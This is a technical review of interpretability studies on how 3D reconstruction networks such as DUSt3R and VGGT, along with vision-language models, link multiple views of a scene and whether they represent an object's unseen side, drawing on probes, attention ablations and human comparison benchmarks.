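*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D shape and rebuilds it. Dora-VAE represented each shape by 4,096 vectors, each associated with a point on the surface. The sparse autoencoder described each vector using about 8 of 512 features. Most features marked position, and were active wherever the object's surface fell within one or more bands along an axis.

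Removing one such feature made parts of the object disappear and reappear elsewhere. Replacing a feature for one region with a feature for another moved parts to the new region without changing their local form. The decoder therefore uses these features to place parts of the object. Gradually weakening a feature often had little effect at first, then a sudden one, so many of these features act almost like on-off switches.

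However, Dora-VAE receives points sampled from the complete shape. If the shape is a mug, the input includes its back and handle, so the network has no unseen side to fill in. Many image-to-3D models generate a similar set of vectors from a photograph, and would have to produce the vectors for the back without seeing it. The same edits would be more informative in those models.

*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion models that build a surface from a sparse set of points. Moving the points very slightly along the true surface could make the output break into hundreds of pieces. To find the cause, the researchers copied activations from a run that produced an intact sphere into one that produced fragments. In the main model, they first tried this at 512 places where information about the points enters the computation. The sphere was restored only when they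 copied one attention output, in an early block at the first of eight denoising steps.

The activation could prevent the failure, but copying the corresponding activation from the broken run into the intact one did not by itself break the sphere. The points in this experiment covered the whole sphere, so the model was filling small gaps between them rather than producing an unseen side.

Activation patching like this could still be useful for the mugs if a generator had learned what their backs look like. If patching at one location changed a mug's back from blue to red without changing the pattern on the front, that location would be a good candidate for where the generator represents the colour of the unseen side.

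## How DUSt3R and VGGT connect several images of a scene

A network given one photograph of the front of a mug has to predict the back from what it learned in training. A second photograph, taken from behind, shows the back, so the network only has to connect the two views. DUSt3R, a network from 2024, takes two images of a scene and estimates the 3D positions of the surfaces in both. VGGT, from 2025, accepts one to several hundred images. Older software worked in stages, first matching points between images, then calculating the camera positions from the matches, and finally adjusting everything to fit. DUSt3R and VGGT estimate 3D positions directly from the pixels, so the information that connects two views has to be in their activations.

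### Attention within and between images

*Understanding multi-view transformers* (Stary, Gaubil and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUSt3R works. A vision transformer first encodes each image separately into tokens. Two decoders, one per image, then process the tokens in twelve blocks, each with three steps. In *self-attention*, the tokens of one image exchange information. In *cross-attention*, they take in information from the tokens of the other image. Finally, an MLP processes each token on its own.

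Both kinds of attention use the same calculation. Each token produces three vectors: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a_ij* = exp(**q**_*i* · **k**_*j* / √*d*) / Σ_*m* exp(**q**_*i* · **k**_*m* / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key. Token *i* then receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by *a_ij*. Each layer has several *heads*, which do this in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. When *i* and *j* come from different images, a large weight is a connection between two views that a researcher can inspect or remove.

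Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, use a different arrangement for many images:

1. DINOv2 turns each image into patch tokens.
2. The network adds five extra tokens to each image. One is a *camera token*, and the other four are *register tokens*, which take part in the processing but have no output of their own. The first image gets different starting values for these five tokens, which mark it as the reference image.
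3. The tokens pass through 24 layers of attention within each image, alternating with 24 layers of *global attention*, in which every token can draw on the tokens of all the images.
4. The final camera tokens give each camera's position, rotation and field of view. The patch tokens give a depth map, a point map and features for tracking points from image to image.

VGGT's point maps, like DUSt3R's, give all 3D positions in the first camera's coordinates. Suppose the first camera faces a mug with a radius of 4 cm, whose centre is 50 cm away. The nearest point on the front is at *z* = 46. A second camera, 100 cm from the first, faces the mug from the opposite side and is also 46 cm from its surface. In the first camera's coordinates, the back of the mug is at *z* = 100 − 46 = 54. Together, the two point maps place the back 8 cm behind the front, although the first camera can't see it. The real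 outputs are not in centimetres, because the scale cannot be determined from images alone. VGGT's training data are rescaled so that points are on average one unit from the first camera.

The outputs overlap, since a depth map and a camera position together determine a point map. Wang and colleagues got more accurate points by combining depth maps and camera positions than by using the point maps directly, but the network still performed better when trained on all of the outputs. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a later version that no longer outputs point maps but still uses them in training.

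### What the training rewards

DUSt3R's training compares predicted and true positions only at pixels whose true position is available. VGGT's training scores predictions about cameras, pixels and the tracks of points that start at a pixel. If a handle is hidden in every input image, it has no pixel, so training doesn't reward either network for representing it. In contrast, the training of Tatarchenko and colleagues' car network rewarded correct pictures of sides missing from the input.

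Tracking is the task that comes closest to requiring information about a hidden surface. Given a point in one image, VGGT's tracking module estimates where that point is in every other image and whether it is visible there. If the point is on a chip in the handle, the module should mark it as not visible in the front view. However, the module itself compares features from all the images, so the front view's tokens need not contain any information about the chip.

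### How DUSt3R places the second image

To see how DUSt3R's estimate develops, Stary and colleagues trained a separate probe after each step of each decoder block to predict one patch of the point map. Each probe was a five-layer MLP that read a single token. It couldn't compare patches or images, so it couldn't work out the relation between the two cameras itself. This avoids a problem with Huang and colleagues' video-model probe, whose attention layers could work out part of that relation.

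The encoder processes the images separately, so its output serves as a baseline. At this stage, the probes already recovered the shape of the first view well, but the second image's tokens could not yet contain any information about where the first camera was. Any later improvement in placing the second view has to come from the decoder.

For two overlapping photographs of a fire hydrant, the second view had the right rotation after one decoder block, and later blocks corrected its scale and position. For two photographs of similar chairs taken from nearly opposite directions, the second view took several blocks to line up. It took three to six blocks in other difficult scenes, and it never lined up for a tree stump seen from opposite sides.

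Cross-attention moved some patches of the second view towards matching patches of the first, generally those showing surface visible in both images. Patches showing surface visible only in the second image hardly moved. Self-attention then moved them along with the others, which restored the shape of the second view.

To measure this, Stary and colleagues rotated and shifted each predicted second view to fit the true one as well as possible, so that the remaining error came from its shape rather than its placement. Self-attention accounted for a 94% reduction in the error at the decoder's input, while cross-attention increased the error by 11% and the MLPs by 7%. Cross-attention is still useful, but it distorts the second view's shape because it moves only the patches that have a match.

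This suggests how a network could place the back of a mug relative to the front. Suppose photographs from the front and back both show the same part of the side. Cross-attention would align that shared part between the two views, and self-attention would position the handle relative to it.

In the first decoder block, five of the twelve cross-attention heads gave most weight to likely matches. Early blocks often matched different things of the same kind, such as two armrests, while later blocks matched views of the same physical armrest. The share of matches within 16 pixels, the width of one patch, rose from about 40% to more than 60% over the first six blocks. When a patch had no match, these heads tended to attend to a few particular tokens instead.

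Stary and colleagues also looked for a single shared estimate of the second camera's position. In the second decoder block, four self-attention heads attended to the same few tokens whatever the query, so those tokens might have been distributing such an estimate. But disabling these connections did not change where the network placed the second view. The researchers conclude that DUSt3R probably relies on matches instead, although they examined one small version of the network and tested only these tokens.

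### The epipolar constraint

When two cameras photograph the same point, its position in one image limits where it can appear in the other. Write the positions as **x** = (*x*, *y*, 1) and **x**′ = (*x*′, *y*′, 1). Then

**x**′ᵀ*F***x** = 0,

where *F*, the *fundamental matrix*, is a 3-by-3 matrix that is the same for every point in the scene.

Let the second camera be 1 metre to the right of the first and face the same way, and measure image positions as sideways or upward distance divided by depth. *F* then has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0). A point 2 metres to the right of the first camera, 1 metre up and 4 metres ahead appears at (0.5, 0.25) in the first image. It is only 1 metre to the right of the second camera, so it appears there at (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying gives *F***x** = (0, 1, −0.25), and

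**x**′ᵀ*F***x** = 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 1 × (−0.25) = 0.

A false match at (0.25, 0.40) would give 0.15, so the equation rules it out. But a match at (0, 0.25) also gives 0. It corresponds to a point only 2 metres away on the same line of sight from the first camera. The constraint therefore narrows the search to a line, called the epipolar line, and the match's position along it depends on the point's depth.

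With positions measured in this way, *F* = [**t**]×*R*, where *R* is the rotation between the cameras and [**t**]× is a matrix built from the shift between them. For positions in pixels, *F* also depends on the lenses. *F* does not depend on the mug or anything else in the scene, so it is a viewpoint code for a pair of images.

### Reading the matrix and finding the matching heads

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, trained small MLP probes to predict *F* from each layer of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, a newer network for the same task. The probes took as input the camera tokens in VGGT and Depth Anything 3, and the average of the decoder features in DUSt3R. The error measure was the *Sampson error*, roughly the distance in pixels that the two points of a true match would have to move to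 satisfy the equation.

In VGGT, the error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling towards the final layers. In DUSt3R, the probes were accurate from the early decoder blocks onward. The pattern was the same for rendered objects and for photographs of real objects, rooms and outdoor scenes. Linear probes showed the same pattern with larger errors.

None of the networks learned to output *F* directly, but VGGT learns to output the camera positions and lens settings that determine it. VGGT computes these from the camera tokens, so a probe should be able to find *F* in those tokens in the last layers. The sudden appearance of *F* in the middle of the network is more informative.

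Bratulić and colleagues then looked for the source of this information in the attention between images. For each patch in one image, they found the patch in the other that a given head weighted most, and checked whether both showed the same point. In VGGT, the heads that did this well were mostly in layers 10 to 16, starting just before the layer where *F* became readable. The early layers of both VGGT and DUSt3R matched parts of the same kind, such as two different chair legs. Frozen encoders that process one image at a time often make this mistake too, but VGGT's later layers could correct it using the other image.

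*Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) also found that VGGT's global attention concentrates on a small set of token pairs, in a pattern that resembles point matching.

### Disabling the matching heads

To test whether the networks depend on these heads, Bratulić and colleagues set some of their attention to zero and measured the effect on the camera positions in the output, from which they calculated *F*. They did this at four scales:

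- the whole head;
- its connections from a patch to the entire other image;
- its connections to a block of 5 by 5 patches around the true match;
- its connection to the matching patch alone.

Disabling strong matching heads in the middle layers of VGGT and Depth Anything 3 raised the Sampson error so much that the researchers call the result a complete failure. In VGGT, disabling four heads in a single layer was enough to cause substantial damage. In DUSt3R, the early layers mattered most, and the broader interventions often yielded no valid camera position.

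Disabling attention in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. This control is limited because it did not include disabling random heads in the same middle layers. Those layers might be sensitive to any disturbance, whether or not the disabled heads match points.

The narrower interventions partly address this objection. They leave most of a head intact and remove only the connections between patches that show the same point, or the area around it. The damage was smaller but followed the same trend. Removing only the exact match sometimes had little effect, perhaps because neighbouring patches supplied nearly the same information. Bratulić and colleagues caution that the experiments do not prove that matching alone produces the geometry, since the same heads may also do other things.

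### Subtracting what simple image cues predict

You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, studied VGGT's layers to find out which computations they could cut to make it faster. They used *ridge probes*, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to predict depth, surface direction and 3D position for each patch. They also trained a probe on just six numbers for the patch: its row, its column, its red, green and blue values, and the strength of any edge in it. For each layer they then calculated

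*R*²(VGGT features) − *R*²(six image cues).

The second term covers rules such as "patches near the bottom of the picture are close". The remainder rose mainly in layers 11 to 18, where Bratulić and colleagues found the matching heads.

A six-number baseline is modest for tokens that come from DINOv2, which already encodes depth well, so the rise in probe performance from layer to layer is better evidence than performance at any one layer. You et al. scaled the published gains to the largest one for each property, which hides their absolute size. They defined each patch's 3D position relative to its own camera, so the probes show where VGGT's representation of visible surfaces improves but do not test whether VGGT relates one image to another.

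A second experiment addresses that question more directly. You et al. shuffled the keys of all patch tokens in one global layer at a time, so that queries matched the wrong patches. The camera estimate changed most when they did this around layer 15, and the depth estimate around layer 14. However, global attention also connects patches within the same image, and the shuffling disturbed those connections too.

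When global attention was skipped in the last layers (19 to 24), the reconstructed surfaces stayed accurate, but the camera positions drifted badly in long sequences. The camera tokens evidently still need information from other images in these layers, while reconstructing the surfaces no longer does.

### Which images show the same surface

A network that connects views should also detect when two images have nothing in common. In *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on VGGT's frozen features to predict whether two images of a building's interior show any of the same surface. They tested the classifier on buildings that were not in its training data and scored it by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true sets of overlapping pairs.

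| Method | Gibson scenes | HM3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on VGGT features | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Covis, trained for this task | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of VGGT features, no training | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The advantage was largest for pairs with less than 10% overlap, where the classifier scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.34. When the classifier received whole sets of images, its score on Gibson fell to 0.74. Human annotators scored 0.72, which Ziliotto and colleagues treat as only a rough reference.

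The classifier has about 7.5 million weights and compares the two images directly, so some of its success may come from its own training. Similarity alone, which needs no training, did much worse. Ziliotto and colleagues do not report running the same classifier on DINOv2 or an untrained VGGT, which would have separated the effect of the classifier's training from that of VGGT's features.

The comparison of layers is a partial control. The classifier still scored 0.82 on Gibson pairs with only the last layer, but it scored 0.30 with only the first twelve. Since the method was the same, the later layers must supply something that the earlier ones lack or hold in a form that is harder for the classifier to use. The size of the gap is less certain. An ordinary vision transformer trained for the task scored 0.47, so 0.30 looks low even for features with no information about how the images are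 related, and the first twelve layers reached 0.53 on whole sets of images.

The classifier also learned how much weight to give each layer. It gave almost none to the early layers, and for image pairs without overlap it relied most on layer 17. Ziliotto and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The weights show which layers were useful to their classifier, but VGGT itself may use the information differently.

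### A temporary link between parts of a scene

A multi-view object representation needs information about the object's unseen side, a link between views, and reuse of information. DUSt3R and VGGT provide good evidence of a link, because it is visible in the attention weights and removing it damages the output. They also reuse information, since the estimated position of one camera depends on information from another image.

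The link is temporary, though. It consists of activations, so if VGGT later receives the front view alone, nothing from the earlier run remains.

VGGT also connects places in a scene rather than objects. It matches the table's grain as readily as the mug's glaze, and it can place the back of the mug correctly by matching the table around it. None of its outputs marks which points belong to the mug. If someone moved the mug to another table between photographs, the surroundings would no longer help, and the two images would not share one set of scene coordinates. Point tracking could still connect the mug's visible parts, and Wang and colleagues report that, after further training, VGGT's features improve tracking of moving things.

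When objects look identical, linking them across images depends on their surroundings. Bratulić and colleagues rendered several copies of a symmetric object, such as a bottle, arranged in a circle. When the lighting cast shadows that distinguished the positions, VGGT did much better than older matching methods. When the lighting was symmetric too, all the methods failed because nothing in the images showed which copy was which.

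### Whether one image's tokens carry what only another image shows

Given one photograph of a mug from the front and one from behind, VGGT makes its predictions about the back of the mug at the pixels of the photograph from behind. The front view's tokens might contain nothing about the back. They can attend to the other photograph's tokens in every global attention layer, but training does little to make them retain the back's colour, since the depth and position of the front do not depend on it.

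None of the probes described above tested for such content. Stary and colleagues used probes to read the positions of surfaces from the tokens of the image that showed them. They found that the first view served as a fixed reference while the second moved into place, as one would expect if the front's tokens mainly described the front. But a probe for position would not detect a colour copied from the other image.

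The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Bratulić and colleagues covered parts of one image. They rendered 40 objects from pairs of cameras 10 to 25 degrees apart, chose patches with a known match, and painted white squares over them and their neighbours in one of the two images, so that the covered surface was visible only in the other. On average, about half of the heads that had matched a patch still matched it when it was covered, and the error in *F* rose only slightly. Bratulić and colleagues conclude that VGGT fills in the missing matches, possibly because DINOv2's training includes predicting hidden patches.

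The covered tokens must therefore carry some information about which part of the other image they correspond to, but this could be just a location, without the colour or shape of the surface underneath. The patches around the white square still have visible matches, so a token in the middle could get its match by interpolation. The cameras are also so close together that matching patches are near the same place in both images, so a head that favoured similar positions would often be right.

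An experimenter could separate location from content by giving the covered surface a random colour and training a probe to read that colour from the covered tokens. If the probe succeeded, that would show that surface detail had passed from one image into the tokens of another. The back of a mug would still be a harder case, because the front view has no patch for it, not even a covered one.

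## Object-matching and rotation tests on people and models

VGGT can match points between two photographs of the same scene. Psychologists' tests of shape perception often require something similar, such as deciding whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. Several research groups have given such tests to networks, and some have compared the results with people's. A network can pass many of these tests by comparing surfaces visible in the pictures, so a high score does not require information about an object's unseen side.

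### Finding the odd one out

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used a task with three pictures. Two of them, A and A′, show the same object from different angles, and the task is to pick out the third, B, which shows a different object. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to invented abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials, and nobody saw the same object in more than one trial.

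The researchers did not train VGGT for this task. Instead, they used the confidence value that it outputs with its depth estimate for each pixel. If *e* is the error in depth and *c* is the confidence, VGGT's training minimises, in simplified form,

*c* × *e* − α log *c*,

where α is a constant. The first term penalises confident errors and the second rewards confidence. The minimum is at *c* = α/*e*, so the best confidence halves when the expected error doubles.

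A second picture of the same object helps VGGT estimate depth, but a picture of a different object should not. Bonnen and colleagues therefore ran VGGT on each of the three possible pairs and averaged its confidence. Suppose A and A′ show the same object and B shows a different one, and the values are 8 for A and A′, 5 for A and B, and 4 for A′ and B. The pairs with A average 6.5, those with A′ average 6, and those with B average 4.5, so B is the odd one out. With three pictures, this method always picks the pair with the highest confidence as the match.

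The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect performance 100%. The last column converts their figures back to ordinary accuracy for a choice among three pictures.

| | Rescaled accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0 | 88.7 |
| People | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5 | 52.3 |

The difference in accuracy between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. DUSt3R and two other multi-view networks were less accurate than people. VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people found hard. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% when the gap in VGGT's confidence between matching and non-matching pairs was smallest to 92.5% when it was largest.

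### Different readouts for VGGT and DINOv2

VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its encoder, but the gap between their scores may reflect their different readouts as well as VGGT's multi-view training. DINOv2 encoded each picture separately, and the researchers picked the one whose features had the lowest cosine similarity to the others. VGGT received the pictures in pairs, so its attention layers could match points between them before it produced any confidence value.

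Cosine similarity reflects everything in the features, including colour and pose. Front views of two different chairs may therefore have more similar features than front and side views of one chair. As with matching points, a trained probe might do much better, so DINOv2's low score doesn't show that its features lack the necessary shape information.

In a second analysis, Bonnen and colleagues also used cosine similarity for VGGT. After each of the 24 layers that follow the encoder, they compared the pictures' patch tokens and chose the least similar picture. They defined the *solution layer* as the earliest layer at which this choice is correct and remains so in every later layer. If the choice is right at layer 9, wrong at layer 12 and right from layer 14 onward, the solution layer is 14. This analysis is closer to the DINOv2 test, but VGGT still processed the pictures in pairs.

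People took about 31 milliseconds longer to respond for each additional layer that VGGT needed to solve a trial. Across groups of trials, the correlation between solution layer and response time was 0.796. It fell to 0.159, still statistically significant, after the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence. They caution that the same trials may be hard for both people and VGGT even if the two solve them differently. For example, people can look back and forth between the pictures, whereas VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

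The researchers also inspected VGGT's attention for a few hand-picked points. At layer 15, a point on one view of a chair attended to the same part of the chair in the other view. Bratulić and colleagues found most of VGGT's strong matching heads in layers 10 to 16, so VGGT probably solves the task by matching visible points.

Matching visible points is enough here because the two views of an object usually share some surface. If A showed only the front of an unfamiliar object and A′ only its back, it might be impossible to tell that they showed the same object. VGGT's success is good evidence that it can link views of an object, even one photographed apart from any scene, but no evidence that the tokens for one view contain anything about a side visible only in the other.

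### Telling a rotated object from its mirror image

In 1971, Shepard and Metzler showed people two pictures of block figures and asked whether the figures were the same or mirror images. People took longer as the angle between the figures increased, as if they were rotating one figure in their minds. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, adapted this test for four families of vision transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

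Each of several tasks had 20,000 pairs of pictures, and half of the pairs included a mirrored copy. The block figures had five to nine cubes. In the easiest version, the camera moved around the figure at a constant height, and in the hardest, the camera's height could also change freely. Other tasks used rotated words, or three to six pieces of fruit on a table.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the patch tokens of each picture into a vector **z** and trained a small network *f* to compare the two vectors:

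p(same) = σ(**w** · |*f*(**z**₁) − *f*(**z**₂)| + *b*).

This test is stricter than it may seem. A picture of a mirrored figure is the same as a flipped picture of the original figure from another angle. If the averaged features ignored left-right flips, as they do in Farzmahdi and colleagues' simplified explanation, the probe could not tell the two figures apart. Detecting colours and parts alone would not help either, because both figures have the same ones.

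Every family had some success with the easiest block figures. The Base and Large versions of the supervised classifier did best in early layers, while CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did best in the middle ones. Accuracy then usually fell towards the last layer. MAE, which the researchers tested separately, failed at every layer.

Accuracy also fell as the allowed change in camera height increased. When the height could vary freely, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded at all, and only around layer 18. The study's title therefore overstates what most of the networks can do. For the fruit, accuracy fell as the pieces hid more of one another. Moving the camera around the table only rotates the image when the camera is directly overhead, but from lower down, one piece can block another.

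The probe could solve these tasks by comparing the arrangement of visible parts. Flat words have no far side, and two views of a block figure often show many of the same cubes. Success shows that the features preserve spatial arrangement well enough to distinguish left from right. The failures with hidden fruit are harder to interpret, because if a melon completely hides a banana in one picture, even a perfect representation of the visible scene would leave the banana's position unknown.

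### Seeing from another position

Another test requires the network to determine what is visible from a position other than the camera's. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a small green camera and a red ball in realistic scenes. For each picture, they asked whether the green camera or the ball was closer to the viewer, and whether the ball was visible from the green camera. Both questions used the same pictures, so differences in picture quality could not explain a difference in scores.

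The researchers tested 327 networks, most of them with linear probes on activations near the output. People were 74.7% accurate on depth order and 86.8% accurate on visibility. Fifteen networks came within the range of human accuracy on depth order, and three exceeded it. On visibility, the best network scored 53.8%. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, in versions now several generations old, scored 50% to 52%.

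A linear probe may be badly suited to the visibility question, which depends on how the camera, the ball and any obstacle between them are arranged. Linsley and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned 317 of the networks on 7,480 pictures, which changed the networks' own weights. After this training, four of the networks reached human accuracy on visibility in new scenes.

To find out how these networks did the task, the researchers made a modified version called VPT-Strategy. They kept the viewer and a central object still while moving the green camera and ball past the object in small steps, so that the ball disappeared from the green camera's view and later reappeared. People were 87% accurate, but the best fine-tuned network scored 66%. If 317 networks guessed independently on the 100 test pictures, the best would be expected to score about 64%, so the 66% may be mostly luck. Only three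 people took this version, so its human figure is less certain than the other two.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned networks relied on the size and position of the camera and ball in the image rather than computing the line of sight. Maps of the pixels that influenced each decision showed that the networks had located both objects, so failing to find them does not explain the errors.

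Visible features can be enough for this task when the obstacle is thin. A thick obstacle may block the line with a part that extends away from the viewer. A network would then need to estimate the obstacle's hidden shape, which it could do from knowledge of the category. Failure doesn't show that networks lack information about unseen sides, because they may just be unable to combine the positions of three objects.

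### Choosing an object's left view

*Vision-language models* (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text, so researchers can ask them directly about an object's other sides. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. In one task, the model receives an object's front view and must choose its left view from three candidates. In another, it must choose the view that would result from turning the object by a stated angle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

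| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Which picture shows the named view? | 33.3 | 65.3 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Which picture shows the object after this turn? | 25.0 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the twelve models. The nearly perfect scores on the first task mean little because a model only had to notice whether two files were identical. The researchers used the same photograph twice whenever the object had not turned.

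In the task of finding the left view, all the candidates show the same object. If that object is a sofa, a model can use general knowledge of sofas to pick the candidate in which the seat faces the correct way, without having predicted the fabric or shape of this sofa's left side. To test whether the model knows those details of the unseen side, the candidates would have to be left views of different sofas, with sides assigned at random like the backs in the mug test.

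Wang and colleagues also used linear probes to test whether the models held more information about rotation than their answers reflected. They averaged the vision encoder's features for each picture, gave the probe the absolute difference between the two averages, and tested it on objects that were not in its training data. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes at layer 8 scored between 28 and 39 for small, medium and large turns. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored slightly below 0. A probe on the language component's activations just before the answer scored 17 to 19 points higher than the model's own answer.

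The researchers then trained a decoder to estimate the size of a turn from the frozen visual features, and gave the estimate to the model as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at choosing the view after a stated turn from 32.8% to 49.0%. Estimates taken from other examples lowered the models' average scores, so the content of the text mattered. Qwen3-VL-8B had evidently made poor use of the information in its visual features.

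The improvement also shows how a model could do this task without inferring what the hidden side looks like. It could estimate the angle between the reference photograph and each candidate, then choose the candidate whose angle matches the stated turn.

### When extra views help

A model given several pictures may do better because it links them or because it gets several chances at the same question. In *MultiView-Bench*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) placed objects around a central one in artificial scenes with marked axes. The task was to state, for each of the three axes, whether a target object was in the positive direction, the negative direction or neither. This gives 27 possible answers, so guessing is right 3.7% of the time.

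With one picture, none of the 15 models scored above 34%. With six pictures, all eight newer models improved, by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Five of the seven older models improved too, by an average of 12.2 points. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, went from 24.3% to 56.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score with six pictures in the hardest arrangement, at 63.3%.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the larger gains as better integration of views. Some integration seems likely, because one picture may not show whether an object is high up or just far away, and a second angle can show which. But a model could also improve by answering separately for each picture and choosing the most common answer. The researchers' own add-on system works much like this, asking a model for a judgement from each viewpoint and adding up the results. Even with at most six pictures, it raised GPT-5's accuracy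 from 49% to 61%.

The models often misread the directions of the axes, and their accuracy generally fell when the researchers turned the axes away from their usual positions. Matching objects between views was not the main source of error. A model can therefore score low because it has trouble with coordinates, even if it has linked the objects correctly.

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, designed a counting task that separates these possibilities better. The model receives two photographs of a real scene and has to count the different objects of a given kind. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets visible in the two photographs, the answer is

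|*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂| = |*S*₁| + |*S*₂| − |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|.

If two photographs each show three chairs and only two of the chairs appear in both, there are 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 chairs in total. Neither the larger count (3) nor the sum (6) is correct, so a model has to identify which chairs appear twice. If one photograph shows every chair in the other, the larger count is correct, and the model can answer without matching chairs.

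| Model | Same objects in both views (%) | One view contains all (%) | Each view adds some (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 34.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0 | 57.3 | 14.5 |

Accuracy was lowest in the last column for all twelve models. Part of the drop may have other causes, because these scenes could also contain more objects or more partly visible ones. Still, the result casts doubt on whether the models did well on the easier pairs by linking individual objects. Even the harder pairs only require matching visible objects, so success on them would be evidence that a model links objects, but not that it represents unseen content.

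A second task came closer to testing which parts of a scene a model represents as hidden. The researchers added an object or visual artefact to one photograph in each pair. The pair was inconsistent if the other photograph should also have shown the addition, and compatible if its location was hidden or out of frame there. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.7%, where guessing would score 50%, and two models answered "yes" to every pair. The models evidently did not work out reliably what each camera could see. Passing the test requires knowing that the location was hidden, but not what any object looks like from behind.

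### Scene layout in the language model's activations

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, searched two VLMs for an internal map of object positions. They showed the models short videos of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a flat floor and probed the activations of the language component.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe identified shapes perfectly and colours with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Position was much harder to read. The *R*² was −0.09 for the horizontal coordinate *x*, which is worse than always predicting the average, and 0.28 for the vertical coordinate *z*. Wang and Gao link the *z* result to depth cues. But they had set *z* to each object's radius so that the object would rest on the floor, so the probe may have read size instead.

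They then tried to remove colour and shape from the activations. For each kind of object, such as a red cube, they averaged its activations over many scenes. Its position varied at random, so the average should mainly keep what stayed constant. If the columns of *W* are the main directions of these averages, the remaining activation is

**h̃** = **h** − *WW*ᵀ**h**.

In the middle layers, the three main directions of variation in **h̃** roughly reproduced the layout of the scene. This is surprising after the probe's failure, since a linear probe can learn to ignore colour without help. The probe may have failed because its penalty on large weights suppressed the position signal, which accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the original activations.

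Two interventions tested whether the models used this layout. In the first, Wang and Gao swapped the objects' colours without moving them and repeated the questions. When asked which of two objects was closer to a third, the model changed 41.0% of its answers, compared with 48.6% when the objects swapped positions. Wang and Gao conclude that the model relied on colour instead of position. However, the questions identified objects by colour and shape. After the colour swap, "the magenta cube" might be somewhere else or no longer exist, so even a model with a perfect map of the objects could have changed its answer.

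In the second, they steered an object's activations at layer 12 along the direction for *x*. The probe's estimate moved the intended way in 54 of 60 trials, while a control direction had no consistent effect. They present this as evidence that the model uses the layout, but they measured the probe's estimate, not the model's answers. They had chosen the direction for *x* because it moves the probe's estimate and the control because it does not, so much of the result follows algebraically from that choice, as in Zhou and colleagues' intervention on depth.

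Their fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence because it measured answers. During training, they added a penalty that made the activations of neighbouring objects more similar:

½ Σ *w_ij* ‖**h̃**_*i* − **h̃**_*j*‖²,

where *w_ij* is larger for objects that are closer together. After 500 training steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.3% on MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning from partial views. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 41.3%. The penalty used the objects' true positions, which ordinary fine-tuning did not, but training the model to write those positions as text gave only 38.5%. Organising the activations by position therefore seems to help the model answer, although this doesn't show that the original model already used such a map.

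Even an accurate map of this kind gives only each object's position, so it could leave out the object's unseen side, as a viewpoint code could.
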